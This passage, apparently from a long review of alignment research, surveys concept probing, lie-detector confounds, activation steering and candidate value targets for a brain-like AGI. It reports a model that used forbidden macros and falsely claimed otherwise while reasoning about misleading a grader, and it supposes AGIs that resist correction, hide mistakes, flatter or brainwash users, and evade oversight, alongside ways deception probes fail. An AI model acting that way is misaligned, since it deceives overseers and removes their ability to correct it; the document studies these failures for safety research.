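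Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They showed that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match across layers. In one family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its sign when they compared fixed layers and prepared the data as in 2024, so they consider large-scale convergence an open question. They also attribute at least part of the collapse in large collections to the test becoming stricter, since the ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer together than the ten nearest out of 1,024.

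*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes a different distinction, between how items are related and how far apart they are. It reports that networks share relations across the whole collection, measured by the shortest set of links that connects every item. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the neighbour test.

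All these scores measure resemblance, which doesn't establish that a pattern in one network would do the same job in another. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without an independent way to determine what a pattern represents, researchers risk mistaking accidental correlation for shared meaning. It suggests looking at how networks use their representations in tasks.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, ran a test of this kind on systems somewhat closer to a brain-like AGI. They trained a predictor on top of each of several frozen vision networks of different types to forecast what happens next in five simulated environments. During training, the predictors built on transformers, the design behind today's language models, grew more similar to one another, while the predictor built on ResNet, an older design, remained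 different from them.

They then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three layers of another, and trained only a small adapter between them. In a maze task, one such hybrid succeeded 90 percent of the time, while both originals succeeded every time. In a harder task with a wall, it succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 90 and 86 percent for the originals. Of two hybrids that began with a weaker planner's layers, one succeeded 2 percent of the time and the other never did. So networks can share enough structure for one to use another's representations, but this depends on the pair and the task. A brain-like AGI's human-like learning should help its concepts match people's, but its senses, body and drives could all be different.

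Researchers have also found similarity between language models whose reasoning differs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they resemble one another mainly in how they process inputs, and most of all on hard problems where their reasoning fails. Networks with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity and trained ones scored 0.612, so a shared architecture accounts for much of the resemblance. If an AGI also processes inputs as people do but reasons differently, its concept of helpfulness could respond to the same sentences as a person's and still play a different part in its plans.

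Comparing networks with brains would be more relevant, since the AGI's concepts have to match people's. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes testing whether the factors thought to make networks converge, such as scale and training, also make them resemble brain activity more closely. Such a test needs careful statistics. Gröger and colleagues cite work in which the choice of similarity measure greatly changed which networks looked most like the brain, and other work in which flexible statistical fits inflated the measured similarity.

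### From dogs to flourishing

These experiments used photographs, captions, reasoning problems and simulated tasks, and none tested a concept like flourishing. They best support the natural abstraction hypothesis for broad, concrete categories, which the theory also fits best. A less technical post, also titled *Natural Latents*, gives the example of dogs, whose general properties form a natural latent between individual dogs. A learner that has met many dogs has good reason to store those properties once rather than separately for each dog.

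Flourishing doesn't fit the definition so easily. If the two observations are a person's health and their friendships, redundancy fails because neither is enough to tell whether the person is flourishing. Plenty of healthy people are miserable, for example. Mediation also fails if people can flourish in different ways. Someone who hears that a flourishing person is seriously ill may reasonably guess that they have unusually good friends, so the two observations are still connected.

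How people use the word "flourishing" is a better candidate. If someone split a huge library in half at random, a reader could probably learn the usage from either half, and would learn much the same thing from each. An AGI that learns from human language should therefore form a concept of what people call flourishing, including how they disagree about it. This concept should work well for clear cases, such as a thriving town or a famine. It would help less in choosing between two futures if people have never discussed them or use the word in conflicting ways about them.

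### Matching the AGI's world model to a readable one

Byrnes would like to prove that an AGI is motivated by, for example, honesty, but thinks that probably nobody can. One approach would be to precisely define objects in three-dimensional space and state the AGI's goals in terms of them. Byrnes took this to be Wentworth's programme and doubted that it would work, because honesty, solar cell efficiency and even daytime are hard to describe as arrangements of objects.

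Wentworth replied in the comments that natural abstractions need not be objects with a location, and described daytime as information repeated across many places. He added that engineers might not need to define every human concept. For instance, if corrigibility turned out to be a natural abstraction, it could make many other definitions unnecessary.

Byrnes then pointed out that an AGI will invent concepts that no human has. Wentworth expects these to be the same kind of concepts that humans have, so people could learn them, much as someone who grew up in a desert could learn what snow is. But people can understand a new thing without knowing whether to care about it. Byrnes thinks that people decide this partly by consulting their own feelings, and that an AI able to reproduce the process would have to contain something like a whole human-like AGI. Wentworth expects, without much confidence,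 that the part of human thinking that produces values can be separated from the rest. Neither offered evidence that would resolve the disagreement.

Byrnes's other approach starts from a reference model that people can read, such as Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge with hundreds of thousands of labelled concepts. Engineers would try to match its concepts with patterns in the AGI's world model. Byrnes expects a fuzzy match at best, in which one concept may correspond to several patterns, one pattern to several concepts, and some concepts and patterns to nothing. He doesn't see how anyone could prove much from it. He has a little hope because computers can learn to translate between two languages without seeing any translated sentences. If parts of two models have the same internal structure, they are probably about the same thing.

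Researchers have done something similar with neural networks. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Jha and colleagues for translating one network's representations into another's without any matched examples. It requires that an item translated there and back should end up where it started. Koepke and colleagues also cite work by Schnaus and colleagues that matches images with language without using known pairs, but they warn that such results come from restricted settings. Schnaus and colleagues used image collections with 100 categories, where matching broad similarities may be enough. In a reference model the size of Cyc, "flourishing" would be close to happiness, health and success, and broad similarities might not be enough to tell them apart.

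## How can one concept be found in an unlabelled world model?

If the AGI has a concept of human flourishing, engineers can look for it by showing the system material that should evoke the concept, recording the activations, and fitting a detector to them. Byrnes would train a thought assessor on videos in which people have labelled both good examples of flourishing and moments when someone says "human flourishing". He expects the assessor to become linked most strongly to the concept of flourishing, and more weakly to related ones such as happiness, love and wisdom. He calls this method lousy but says it might work after much more thought.

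No brain-like AGI exists to try it on, but researchers have fitted many such detectors, called probes, to image classifiers and large language models. Much of the recent work tries to detect lies, which is useful here because Byrnes would want an assessor for deception, and because lying, like flourishing, doesn't always look or sound the same.

### Two kinds of detector

At any moment, the activations of a network's units form a list of numbers, z. The simpler detector comes from averaging. Let μ₊ be the average activation at the moments that people marked and μ₋ the average at all the others. The difference between them is a direction in the space of activations:

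d = μ₊ − μ₋

The detector scores a new activation by how far it extends in that direction:

s(z) = (z · d) / ‖d‖

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and ‖d‖ is the length of d.

A logistic probe learns a list of weights v and a constant b, and outputs a probability that the concept is present:

p(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v · z + b))

Training adjusts v and b to minimise a loss, which is the average of −log p(z) over the marked examples plus the average of −log(1 − p(z)) over the rest. Confident mistakes increase the loss the most. For a marked example, the loss is 0.02 if the probe assigns a probability of 0.98, but 3.9 if it assigns a probability of 0.02.

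Both detectors compute a weighted sum, so they work only if the concept corresponds roughly to one direction. If it doesn't, engineers will notice because the detector will do badly on its test examples, but they will find it harder to notice a detector that does well for the wrong reason.

### Four kinds of clip

Byrnes himself asks how engineers would know that the pattern they found means "human flourishing", and not "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'" or "a person saying them in a YouTube video".

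An AGI might have one unit that responds to the spoken phrase and another that responds to scenes of people flourishing. Engineers might compute a difference of means from four clips.

| Clip | Phrase unit | Flourishing unit | Score if fitted to the first and last clips | Score if fitted to all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrator says "human flourishing" over a village festival | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
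| A lecturer says it in an empty hall | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| The festival without narration | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| A traffic jam without narration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only the first and last clips, the phrase and flourishing are either both present or both absent. The direction is (1, 1), so the detector gives the lecture and the silent festival the same score. A logistic probe does no better. With b = −4, the weights (4, 4), (8, 0) and (0, 8) all give the narrated festival a probability of 0.98 and the traffic jam 0.02, so they have the same loss, even though (8, 0) responds only to the phrase and (0, 8) only to flourishing.

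Adding the other two clips solves this, as long as people mark both festivals and leave the lecture unmarked. The marked clips then average (0.5, 1) and the unmarked clips average (0.5, 0), so the direction is (0, 1). Byrnes also suggests marking the moments when someone says the words, but then the lecture would be marked too, and the direction would again give the phrase and the flourishing equal weight.

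The lecture is also an awkward case because an AGI that understands the lecturer will presumably think about flourishing, so the concept may be active even though the hall is empty. Leaving the lecture unmarked trains the detector to respond more to scenes of people living well than to talk about them. Engineers may want this, because an AGI that valued the mere idea of flourishing could be satisfied with printing posters about it.

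Using only videos causes a different problem, because the flourishing unit might represent "flourishing on a screen". A unit that is active whenever the AGI watches a screen has the same value in all four clips and cancels out of the difference, but this one would not. No set of videos could reveal the problem, so engineers would have to test the detector while the AGI reads, moves around or makes plans.

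Labellers' habits can be just as hard to detect. If the labellers press the button whenever people smile, a detector that has learned to recognise smiles will also do well on new clips labelled by the same people. More footage labelled by them won't help. The engineers need other labellers, and clips of people who smile without flourishing, as in a posed advertisement, or flourish without smiling, like a contented nurse half asleep after a shift.

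Each suspected confound doubles the number of possible feature combinations, so ten yes-or-no features, including the concept itself, make 1,024 kinds of clip. A linear detector can work with fewer kinds if each suspected confound is equally common in the marked and unmarked clips, but engineers can only balance the confounds they have thought of.

### Detectors that learn something else

Real detectors often rely on confounds. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained detectors for 148 kinds of object in an image classifier, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. For each object, they then collected 50 images that lacked it but that the detector classified as containing it. They trained a second detector to pick out these mistakes, using no images of the object. The second detectors correctly sorted 74 percent of new images by whether the object was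 present, compared with 81 percent for the originals and 50 percent for guessing.

Part of the reason is that an activation contained far more numbers than there were training images. A logistic probe could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 objects, which means that many different directions fit the training data. The training algorithm partly determines which one the engineer gets.

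Lie detectors have the same weakness. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three language models. Each model answered factual questions truthfully as an ordinary assistant, and falsely when instructed to play a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a score near 0 means the ranking is backwards.

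Most of the earlier probes the researchers tested on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But the instructions alone were enough to identify the false answers. When they placed both the true and the false answer after the same character's instructions, one probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328, both worse than guessing.

To find out what the probes had learned, von Klinski and colleagues built tests in which truth conflicted with another feature the probes might have been detecting. In one test, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. All but one of the earlier probes usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful, which suggests that they partly detected disobedience. The exception scored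 0.000 on another of the tests.

The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts and included questions that came with instructions to give the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on the shared-character test and stayed above 0.9 on all three models. This is good evidence that breaking up a known confound helps, but it doesn't show that the researchers had found every confound. On Gemma 4, a Google model, one of the earlier probes passed all three confound tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the shared-character test.

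### Testing in new contexts

Researchers usually test a detector out-of-distribution, on cases unlike any in its training data, and it often performs worse there. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), for example, probes for how well someone writes in a foreign language also picked up the language and the topic, and did 37.9 percent worse on unfamiliar collections of texts.

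*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested truth probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. But the probes scored only about 0.55 when a model changed its answer to please the user or was instructed to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the data together did well everywhere, so the network contained a direction that covered every case, which the probes trained on narrower data had missed. This suggests training a detector for flourishing on examples from many walks of life, though the result doesn't show how well the detector would work on a kind of case missing from its training data.

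Varied examples may not be enough by themselves to isolate a concept. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built lie detectors by subtracting a model's average activation when it played honest characters from its average when it played deceptive ones. A detector built from 150 varied questions scored 0.881, lower than the 0.911 scored by one built from the best single family of questions.

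On one set of hazardous questions, nearly all the model's lies are denials of knowledge it has. A detector built from characters who feign ignorance caught 88 percent of these lies, but it also flagged 95 percent of honest denials, because it had mostly learned to recognise the words of a denial. The researchers therefore applied the two-by-two design to lying, holding the wording fixed by looking only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama 3.3 70B, their three main character-based detectors scored between 0.712 and 0.721.

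Those scores are less impressive when compared with chance. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies, and the best 2.5 percent reached at least 0.733. On the full set of questions, where the wording varies, that threshold was 0.926. An engineer who found a "flourishing direction" with a score of 0.9 would need to know how well random directions score on the same clips.

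The researchers built a better detector by designing 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denials into the model's reply after every question, then took the difference of means between the two sets. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies from Llama and 0.840 on those from a second model. It barely beat the random directions on a third model and did not beat them on a fourth, for which there were only 34 lies to test. So the method can isolate something close to "I know this", but an engineer can't assume it will work on the next system.

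In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of 2,000 deception probes, the design of the instructions used to gather training examples explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, more than the choice of training data or layer did. Probes matched to a particular type of deception could improve on the baseline far more than the best single probe used for all types. Flourishing may likewise need several detectors, perhaps one for health and another for friendship, and engineers would then have to decide how to combine them.

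### Seeing what else is active

A detector for one concept is easier to judge if programmers can see what else the AGI is thinking about. Byrnes suggests training a thought assessor for every word in the dictionary, about 30,000 in all, including one for "this thought has something to do with aardvarks". He thinks they might add only 1 percent to the AGI's computation, but he doesn't know. Programmers would use the outputs for debugging and monitoring, and keep them out of the reward. If the flourishing detector's output rose and fell with those of the assessors for "lecture" and "microphone", programmers would have a good reason to distrust it. But the word assessors would also learn from labelled material, so they could be confounded too.

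A sparse autoencoder produces a similar catalogue without labels. This network learns a large dictionary of items as it trains to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call the items features and name each one after training by looking at what activates it. An engineer could search the catalogue for a feature that is active in both festival clips and inactive in the other two.

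Autoencoder features can be less reliable than other methods for detecting a concept. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) compared methods for detecting ten concepts, such as mathematical symbols, in a language model. The concepts came from the labels of an autoencoder's own features, which should have given the autoencoder an advantage, but those features scored only 0.704. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, scored 0.877. The best method, a difference of means, scored 0.892. An AI agent built it from 25 short sentences, arranged in pairs that differed in little besides the concept.

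Balasubramanian and Feizi also used harder negatives, which were texts on the same topic that avoided the concept. On these, the oracle's score fell to 0.756 and the difference of means fell to 0.856. The figures are rough because each concept had only two to eight such texts, but they suggest that the oracle relied partly on topic. All ten concepts were much more concrete than flourishing.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that sparse autoencoders also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, even with larger training sets and larger dictionaries. An AGI's plans will be full of such combinations. They trace the failure to the learned dictionary, so a better way of learning one might fix it.

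Activation oracles have a confound similar to that of the spoken phrase. An oracle can often reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, without detecting how the model interpreted it. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to train oracles not to do this, but their oracles still often invented details. Asking the same question several times helps. In a game where the model hides a secret word, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. In the 19.4 percent of cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3 percent were right.

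Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained one model to describe a language model's activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Descriptions that allow a better reconstruction get a higher reward. The descriptions are right about the theme of a text more often than its details, and may, for instance, name a Korean chronicle that the text never mentions. Knowing the theme might be enough to tell whether a pattern concerns people's lives or speech. But both models start as copies of the language model under study, so the method would not apply directly to a brain-like AGI.

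### Changing the activation

All the checks so far ask whether a pattern appears when it should. A causal test asks whether the system uses it. Engineers add some of the pattern to the activations and observe what changes:

h′ = h + c‖h‖u

Here h is the original activation, u is the detector's direction scaled to length 1, and c sets the strength. Engineers could strengthen the supposed flourishing pattern while the AGI imagines a town. If the imagined town becomes a better place to live, this is evidence that the detector tracks the concept of flourishing. If the AGI imagines someone giving a speech about flourishing, the detector probably tracks the phrase instead.

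Al Zami and colleagues ran such a test on 27 scenarios in which a model had a reason to hide a fact. Adding their deception direction at c = 0.3 cut the average disclosure rate from 0.48 to 0.20, and two random directions had no such effect. But the model also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may have changed how the model spoke, with secrecy as a by-product.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked a model for a random odd number, with instructions implying that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of the model's activations and reconstructed activations from both the original and edited descriptions. Adding the difference between the two as a direction in the model's activations made it give odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it seems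 to have changed the model's representation of the situation. A different edit, meant to change a poem's planned ending from a rabbit to a mouse, worked only about half the time.

A pattern that detects a concept well may do little when strengthened. Ying and colleagues found that their most general truth direction slightly reduced a model's confidence in correct answers, while directions specific to one kind of truth increased it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that detecting deception and controlling it can come apart. This matters most for a value edit, because the valence has to go on a pattern that is active when the AGI plans. A direction that merely accompanies the concept could be useful for monitoring and useless as a place to write a value. (Paying reward on a detector puts it under a different strain, since training then pushes against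 its mistakes.)

### "People deceive" and "I deceive"

Some target concepts are hard to evoke. If the AGI watches a video in which Alice deceives Bob, engineers can record the pattern for one person deceiving another, but for a safety assessor they want the pattern for "I am deceiving someone". Byrnes calls this the first-person problem. He would welcome an AGI that dislikes being deceptive, but if it disliked other people's deception, he would want it shut down before it escaped human control, because it might decide to stop people from lying by whatever means it had.

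One possible solution is to find the AGI's representation of itself and combine it with the pattern for deceiving. Evidence is mixed on whether language models represent themselves distinctly. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) put the same message in three separate conversations, as the model's own words, as the user's, and as part of the system's instructions. In 13 of 25 models, the internal representations differed when the message was the model's own. But *Slot Machines* (2026) found that when an assistant describes itself, models represent its traits in almost the same way as anyone else's.

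The two findings are compatible, because a model could keep track of which words are its own and still store facts about itself in the same format as facts about Alice. If an AGI did this, a detector trained on Alice might well respond to the AGI's own deception, but it would also respond to everyone else's. Engineers would need a second detector to identify who is deceiving, and a way to check that both signals refer to the same act. A brain-like AGI with a body might represent itself more distinctly than a language model does.

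Byrnes also looks to human social instincts. Someone who sees all their friends wearing green lipstick may start to want some, so people evidently turn third-person observations into first-person desires. If researchers learned how the brain does this, they might be able to copy it.

Failing that, engineers could let the AGI act and label its actions. Byrnes finds this frightening. The actions may be dangerous, and the labels can't distinguish "the AGI said something dishonest" from "the AGI was caught saying something dishonest". To find the pattern for "I am being helpful", engineers must catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, but an AGI that helps to gain their trust may act exactly the same. Partly for this reason, Byrnes used flourishing as his example, which footage of other people can evoke.

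Researchers who study lying in language models face a version of this problem, because the easiest way to collect lies is to ask for them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector with an overall score of 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter model almost perfectly identified lies the model had been instructed to tell, but barely distinguished its spontaneous lies from the truth. The spontaneous lies are the ones engineers need to catch, and the high overall score hid the detector's failure on them.

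Reading a model's activations can sometimes reveal insincerity that is not apparent from its behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Its instructions prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The description of its activations included reasoning about how to mislead a grader, which did not appear in its output. Such descriptions also contain invented details, so engineers would need other evidence before labelling an action as insincere.

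### What is true and what a person would believe

The labels can also fail because the labellers are mistaken. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, illustrates this problem with a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera, and the AI predicts what the camera will show. To do this well, it presumably has to represent where the diamond is. Engineers train a second component, the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer.

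Two different reporters would fit these cases. One translates what the AI represents about the diamond into an answer. The other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. Their answers agree whenever people judge correctly. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the first reports that the diamond is gone and the second reports that it is safe.

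"The diamond is there" and "a person would believe the diamond is there" correspond to flourishing and the spoken phrase in the four clips. Engineers can easily film a lecture in an empty hall, but they can't correctly label a case in which they are themselves deceived. A flourishing detector could pick out the wrong concept in the same way, because an AGI that has learned a lot about people will have some idea of what the labellers would take for flourishing. That idea fits their labels at least as well as flourishing does, and better wherever they made mistakes.

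Von Klinski and colleagues tested a related ambiguity by telling a language model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, and checking whether probes followed the truth or Nora's belief. Four of the earlier probes followed the truth almost perfectly, and four others scored between 0.62 and 0.79. So a probe can separate the truth from someone else's belief, at least when the instructions state that belief outright and the truth is simple arithmetic.

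*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained on cases where a model answers truthfully. The correct answer and the model's answer are the same in these cases, so the training data can't determine which one a probe reads. In the game the paper studied, the probes read the true answer in the network's middle layers, but their readings inverted in later layers. An engineer's choice of layer can therefore determine whether the probe follows the correct answer or the model's answer.

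Engineers could stage scenes that deceive the labellers, then check whether the detector's output matches the truth or the labellers' beliefs. For example, they could film a prosperous-looking village whose residents are secretly captives, and give the AGI enough information to work this out. This test wouldn't work for a plan that no person can evaluate, because nobody would know the correct label.

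## Which concept should the AGI value?

Engineers' choice of concept affects how hard the concept is to find and how much damage a slightly wrong match does. Byrnes uses "human flourishing" mostly as a placeholder and considers the best target an open question. The main alternatives are being helpful or corrigible, following instructions, human empowerment (roughly, how many options people have), the welfare of all sentient beings, and coherent extrapolated volition, which is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

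| Candidate | One unit or a composite? | Real examples | Locating it | Own conduct or the world? | A near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human flourishing | One loose unit | Many | Footage of people can evoke it | The world | An AGI that enforces a slightly wrong ideal |
| Being helpful or corrigible | Probably one unit | Many helpful people, few corrigible AIs | Requires catching the AGI being sincere | Own conduct | Flattery, or an AGI that accepts only some corrections |
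| Following instructions | One unit | Many | As for helpfulness, but results are easier to check | Own conduct | Literal or harmful obedience |
| Human empowerment | A composite, though it has a formula | Some | Requires finding people, their actions and the results | The world | An AGI that seeks power for itself |
| Extrapolated volition | One unit at best | None | Turns up discussions of the idea | The world | Unpredictable |
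| Welfare of all sentient beings | A composite | Some, for the parts | Requires several patterns and the links between them | The world | Pleasure with no people left |

### One concept or a whole sentence

A value edit needs a single pattern to write a valence on, and a composite thought may not have one. "The AGI helps people" and "people help the AGI" have the same parts. If valence adds up roughly linearly, as Byrnes supposes, then putting it on the parts gives both thoughts the same score, so engineers need a pattern that is active for the whole idea. Minds form such patterns for complicated ideas that come up often. For example, people who have a mortgage think of it as a single thing, even though the word would take a paragraph to define.

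One reader of Byrnes's introductory series proposed replacing flourishing with the total subjective utility of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious each one is. The reader thought this was simpler because it doesn't require defining "human" and because utility and consciousness might have exact definitions. Byrnes liked the sentiment but considered the proposal a composite thought with several steps. He suspects that a target is harder to install when it takes a longer sentence to describe and has fewer vivid examples. The reader also noted that an AGI might mistakenly count beings that don't exist, as people have often done with spirits.

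Byrnes has a similar worry about AGIs with human-like sympathy. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), he imagines one that spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears, and another that cares as little about people as people care about bacteria. An AGI that cared about the right beings but wanted only for them to feel good might still strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replace them with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

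Extrapolated volition has a different weakness. An AGI that has read enough philosophy may well have a single concept of it, but Byrnes doubts the concept is connected to anything in the world. In his own mind, the things most similar to it are philosophical blog posts and thought experiments. He would have no idea how well a description of a possible future matched humanity's extrapolated volition, but he could judge, at least roughly, whether it looked like human flourishing, because he has seen people live well and badly. An AGI that scored plans by their resemblance to extrapolated volition might therefore favour plans full of philosophical discussion.

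Byrnes also wonders whether ideal reflection has a definite result. Someone with unlimited time to think might go mad, and many people might never reach true beliefs. But his objection to matching plans against the concept doesn't depend on these doubts. Even if extrapolated volition were well defined, the pattern in the AGI's world model could still represent it as a topic of conversation.

Some researchers still think people will eventually have to give an AI good values of its own. One commenter on Byrnes's work argued that this will be necessary because corrigibility won't scale to vastly superintelligent systems. If so, a first AGI with a less ambitious target could help people work out what those values are.

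### Wanting good outcomes or wanting to behave well

Flourishing is a state of the world, and an AGI that wants to bring it about has a reason to stop anyone who gets in the way. If its idea of flourishing is slightly wrong, those people include the engineers who want to fix it. Byrnes would therefore like early AGIs to care about their own conduct, and to regard a bad event they caused as much worse than one they had nothing to do with. People have this attitude, and it is fairly hard to talk them out of it. For example, someone who builds a robot to rob a bank can't plausibly say that only the robot did wrong.

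An AGI with such motives would tend to do nothing when in doubt. Byrnes admits that the same attitude makes people avoid blame and compete for credit, but still thinks it is the safer choice until AGI is very reliable. The drawback is the first-person problem, since footage of other people doesn't show the AGI being helpful.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued at length for corrigibility. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI systems whose overriding objective is to empower certain people, the principals, to guide, correct and control them. If a principal asked for coffee, Harms's ideal agent would check that the principal wanted it hot and black and that the cup wouldn't burn anyone, then fetch it. The agent would also build a bioweapon if a principal asked for one, after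 checking several times that the principal understood the consequences.

Harms considers misuse the greatest weakness of the approach. One of his suggestions is to make the principal the consensus of about five people whom governments have chosen for their wisdom and stability. The approach's advantage is that the AGI would need to know little about what is good, since the principal would judge that. Harms thinks this makes corrigibility a much simpler concept than human values, and so easier to instil through training. He also hopes that a partly corrigible AGI would let people correct its remaining errors.

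Harms insists on a single goal because a second goal can give the AGI a reason to resist correction. Suppose that engineers train an AGI to be both corrigible and ethical, and that it learns a view of ethics that overrates happiness. If it reveals the mistake, the engineers will fix it, and the future will then contain less of what the AGI thinks matters. It might therefore decide that ethics requires keeping quiet. The conflict between the two goals would not resolve itself, since an AGI that cares 60 percent about paperclips and 40 percent about staples has no reason to give up either. Harms would instead have the principals ask for ethical behaviour, so that they can also revise it.

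*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way for an agent to keep another goal and still accept correction. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent updates to its goal without giving anything up, and then pursues that predicted reward myopically, without planning for later rewards. Since the prediction already assumes the agent can prevent updates, it gains nothing by actually preventing them. Hudson reports that the method worked in simple grid worlds and, through written prompts, with language models. It would be harder to apply to a brain-like AGI, which pursues plans for months at a time, and nobody has shown how to make such an AGI's valences myopic without losing that ability.

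Harms also tried to write corrigibility as a formula, which would avoid depending on whatever concept the AGI happened to learn. He took a set of values and measured people's power as how well things go by those values when people's actions express them, minus how well things go when their actions express some other set. An AI that maximised this difference was supposed to do whatever people's actions showed they wanted.

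Harms later found that the minus sign made the formula catastrophic. The first term is computed for a scenario where people act on values that aren't really theirs, and the second, which is subtracted, for one where they act on their real values. An AI that can tell the two scenarios apart can raise its score by serving people in the first and ruining everything in the second. Suppose an outcome scores 10 when the AI serves the values used to judge it, 0 when it serves someone else's, and −10 when it ruins the world. An obedient AI gets 10 − 0 = 10, while an AI that ruins the world whenever people act on their real values gets 10 − (−10) = 20. Since people usually do act on their real values, the second AI would usually ruin the world.

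None of the researchers who read the work had noticed the sign error. Harms withdrew the formula but still recommends the target. The episode counts in favour of using a learned concept, which is a bundle of associations from human language and so is unlikely to contain such an error, though it will contain vaguer ones.

Byrnes has turned against corrigibility. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers three ways to motivate a helpful AGI and dislikes all of them. If it wants people's immediate approval, it will flatter them. If it wants their eventual approval, it has a reason to brainwash them. If it wants to see itself as helpful in the ordinary sense, it may still flatter them, because most people don't think it's kind to keep arguing with someone who would rather agree to disagree.

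He would prefer a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AGI that wants to understand the dangers of superintelligence and explain them to people. He calls corrigibility "strictly worse and harder", though he also expects his preferred plan to fail. He would build the AGI's motives from a dislike of confusion and something like human social drives. Part of his argument depends on a scenario where another group could build a dangerous AGI within months, so just helping people with what they were already doing would come too late. Someone who expects more time has less reason to reject corrigibility, but flattery would be a problem however much time there is.

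### Following instructions

Seth Herd has argued for a narrower target, an AGI that wants to do what particular people tell it. Instructions are easier to recognise than helpfulness. Engineers can record when someone gives one, and for many tasks they can check whether the AGI carried it out. The AGI also doesn't need a complete set of good values in advance, because people can add to its instructions as problems come up.

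In the discussion of *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a supporter of this target applied it to manipulation. The user tells the AGI not to do anything the user would consider manipulation, and to report anything the user might object to. In the supporter's example, the AGI also slightly likes pink ponies. It would have to admit that it had been describing futures full of ponies in flattering terms, and the user could tell it to stop. If the user didn't mind, the supporter thought, the user would probably like a future with many ponies anyway.

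Another commenter replied that the AGI could steer the conversation so that the user never asked the question, or arrange for someone less suspicious to be in charge. The supporter answered that an AGI that really wanted to follow instructions would use all its intelligence to notice such tricks, including its own. They disagree mainly about how strong the AGI's other desires would be. If a detector for "following instructions" also responds to a satisfied user, training on it could create the kind of rival desire that the critic fears.

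### Giving people options

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes that an AGI should maximise people's power over their own future. People's goals differ and change, but health, knowledge and wealth are useful for nearly all of those goals. An AGI that provided these wouldn't need a detailed model of anyone's values.

Empowerment is unusual among the candidates because it has a mathematical definition. It is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions A could carry about a later state of the world S:

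E = max I(A; S)

The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone who could be in any of eight places an hour from now has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If locked doors leave only two of those places within reach, empowerment falls to 1 bit.

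An earlier version of the definition used the agent's sensory input instead of the state of the world. A mirror could raise the score under that version a lot, because every movement changes what the agent sees. The newer version avoids this, but to use it engineers must locate people, their available actions and the relevant states in the AGI's world model, rather than a single concept.

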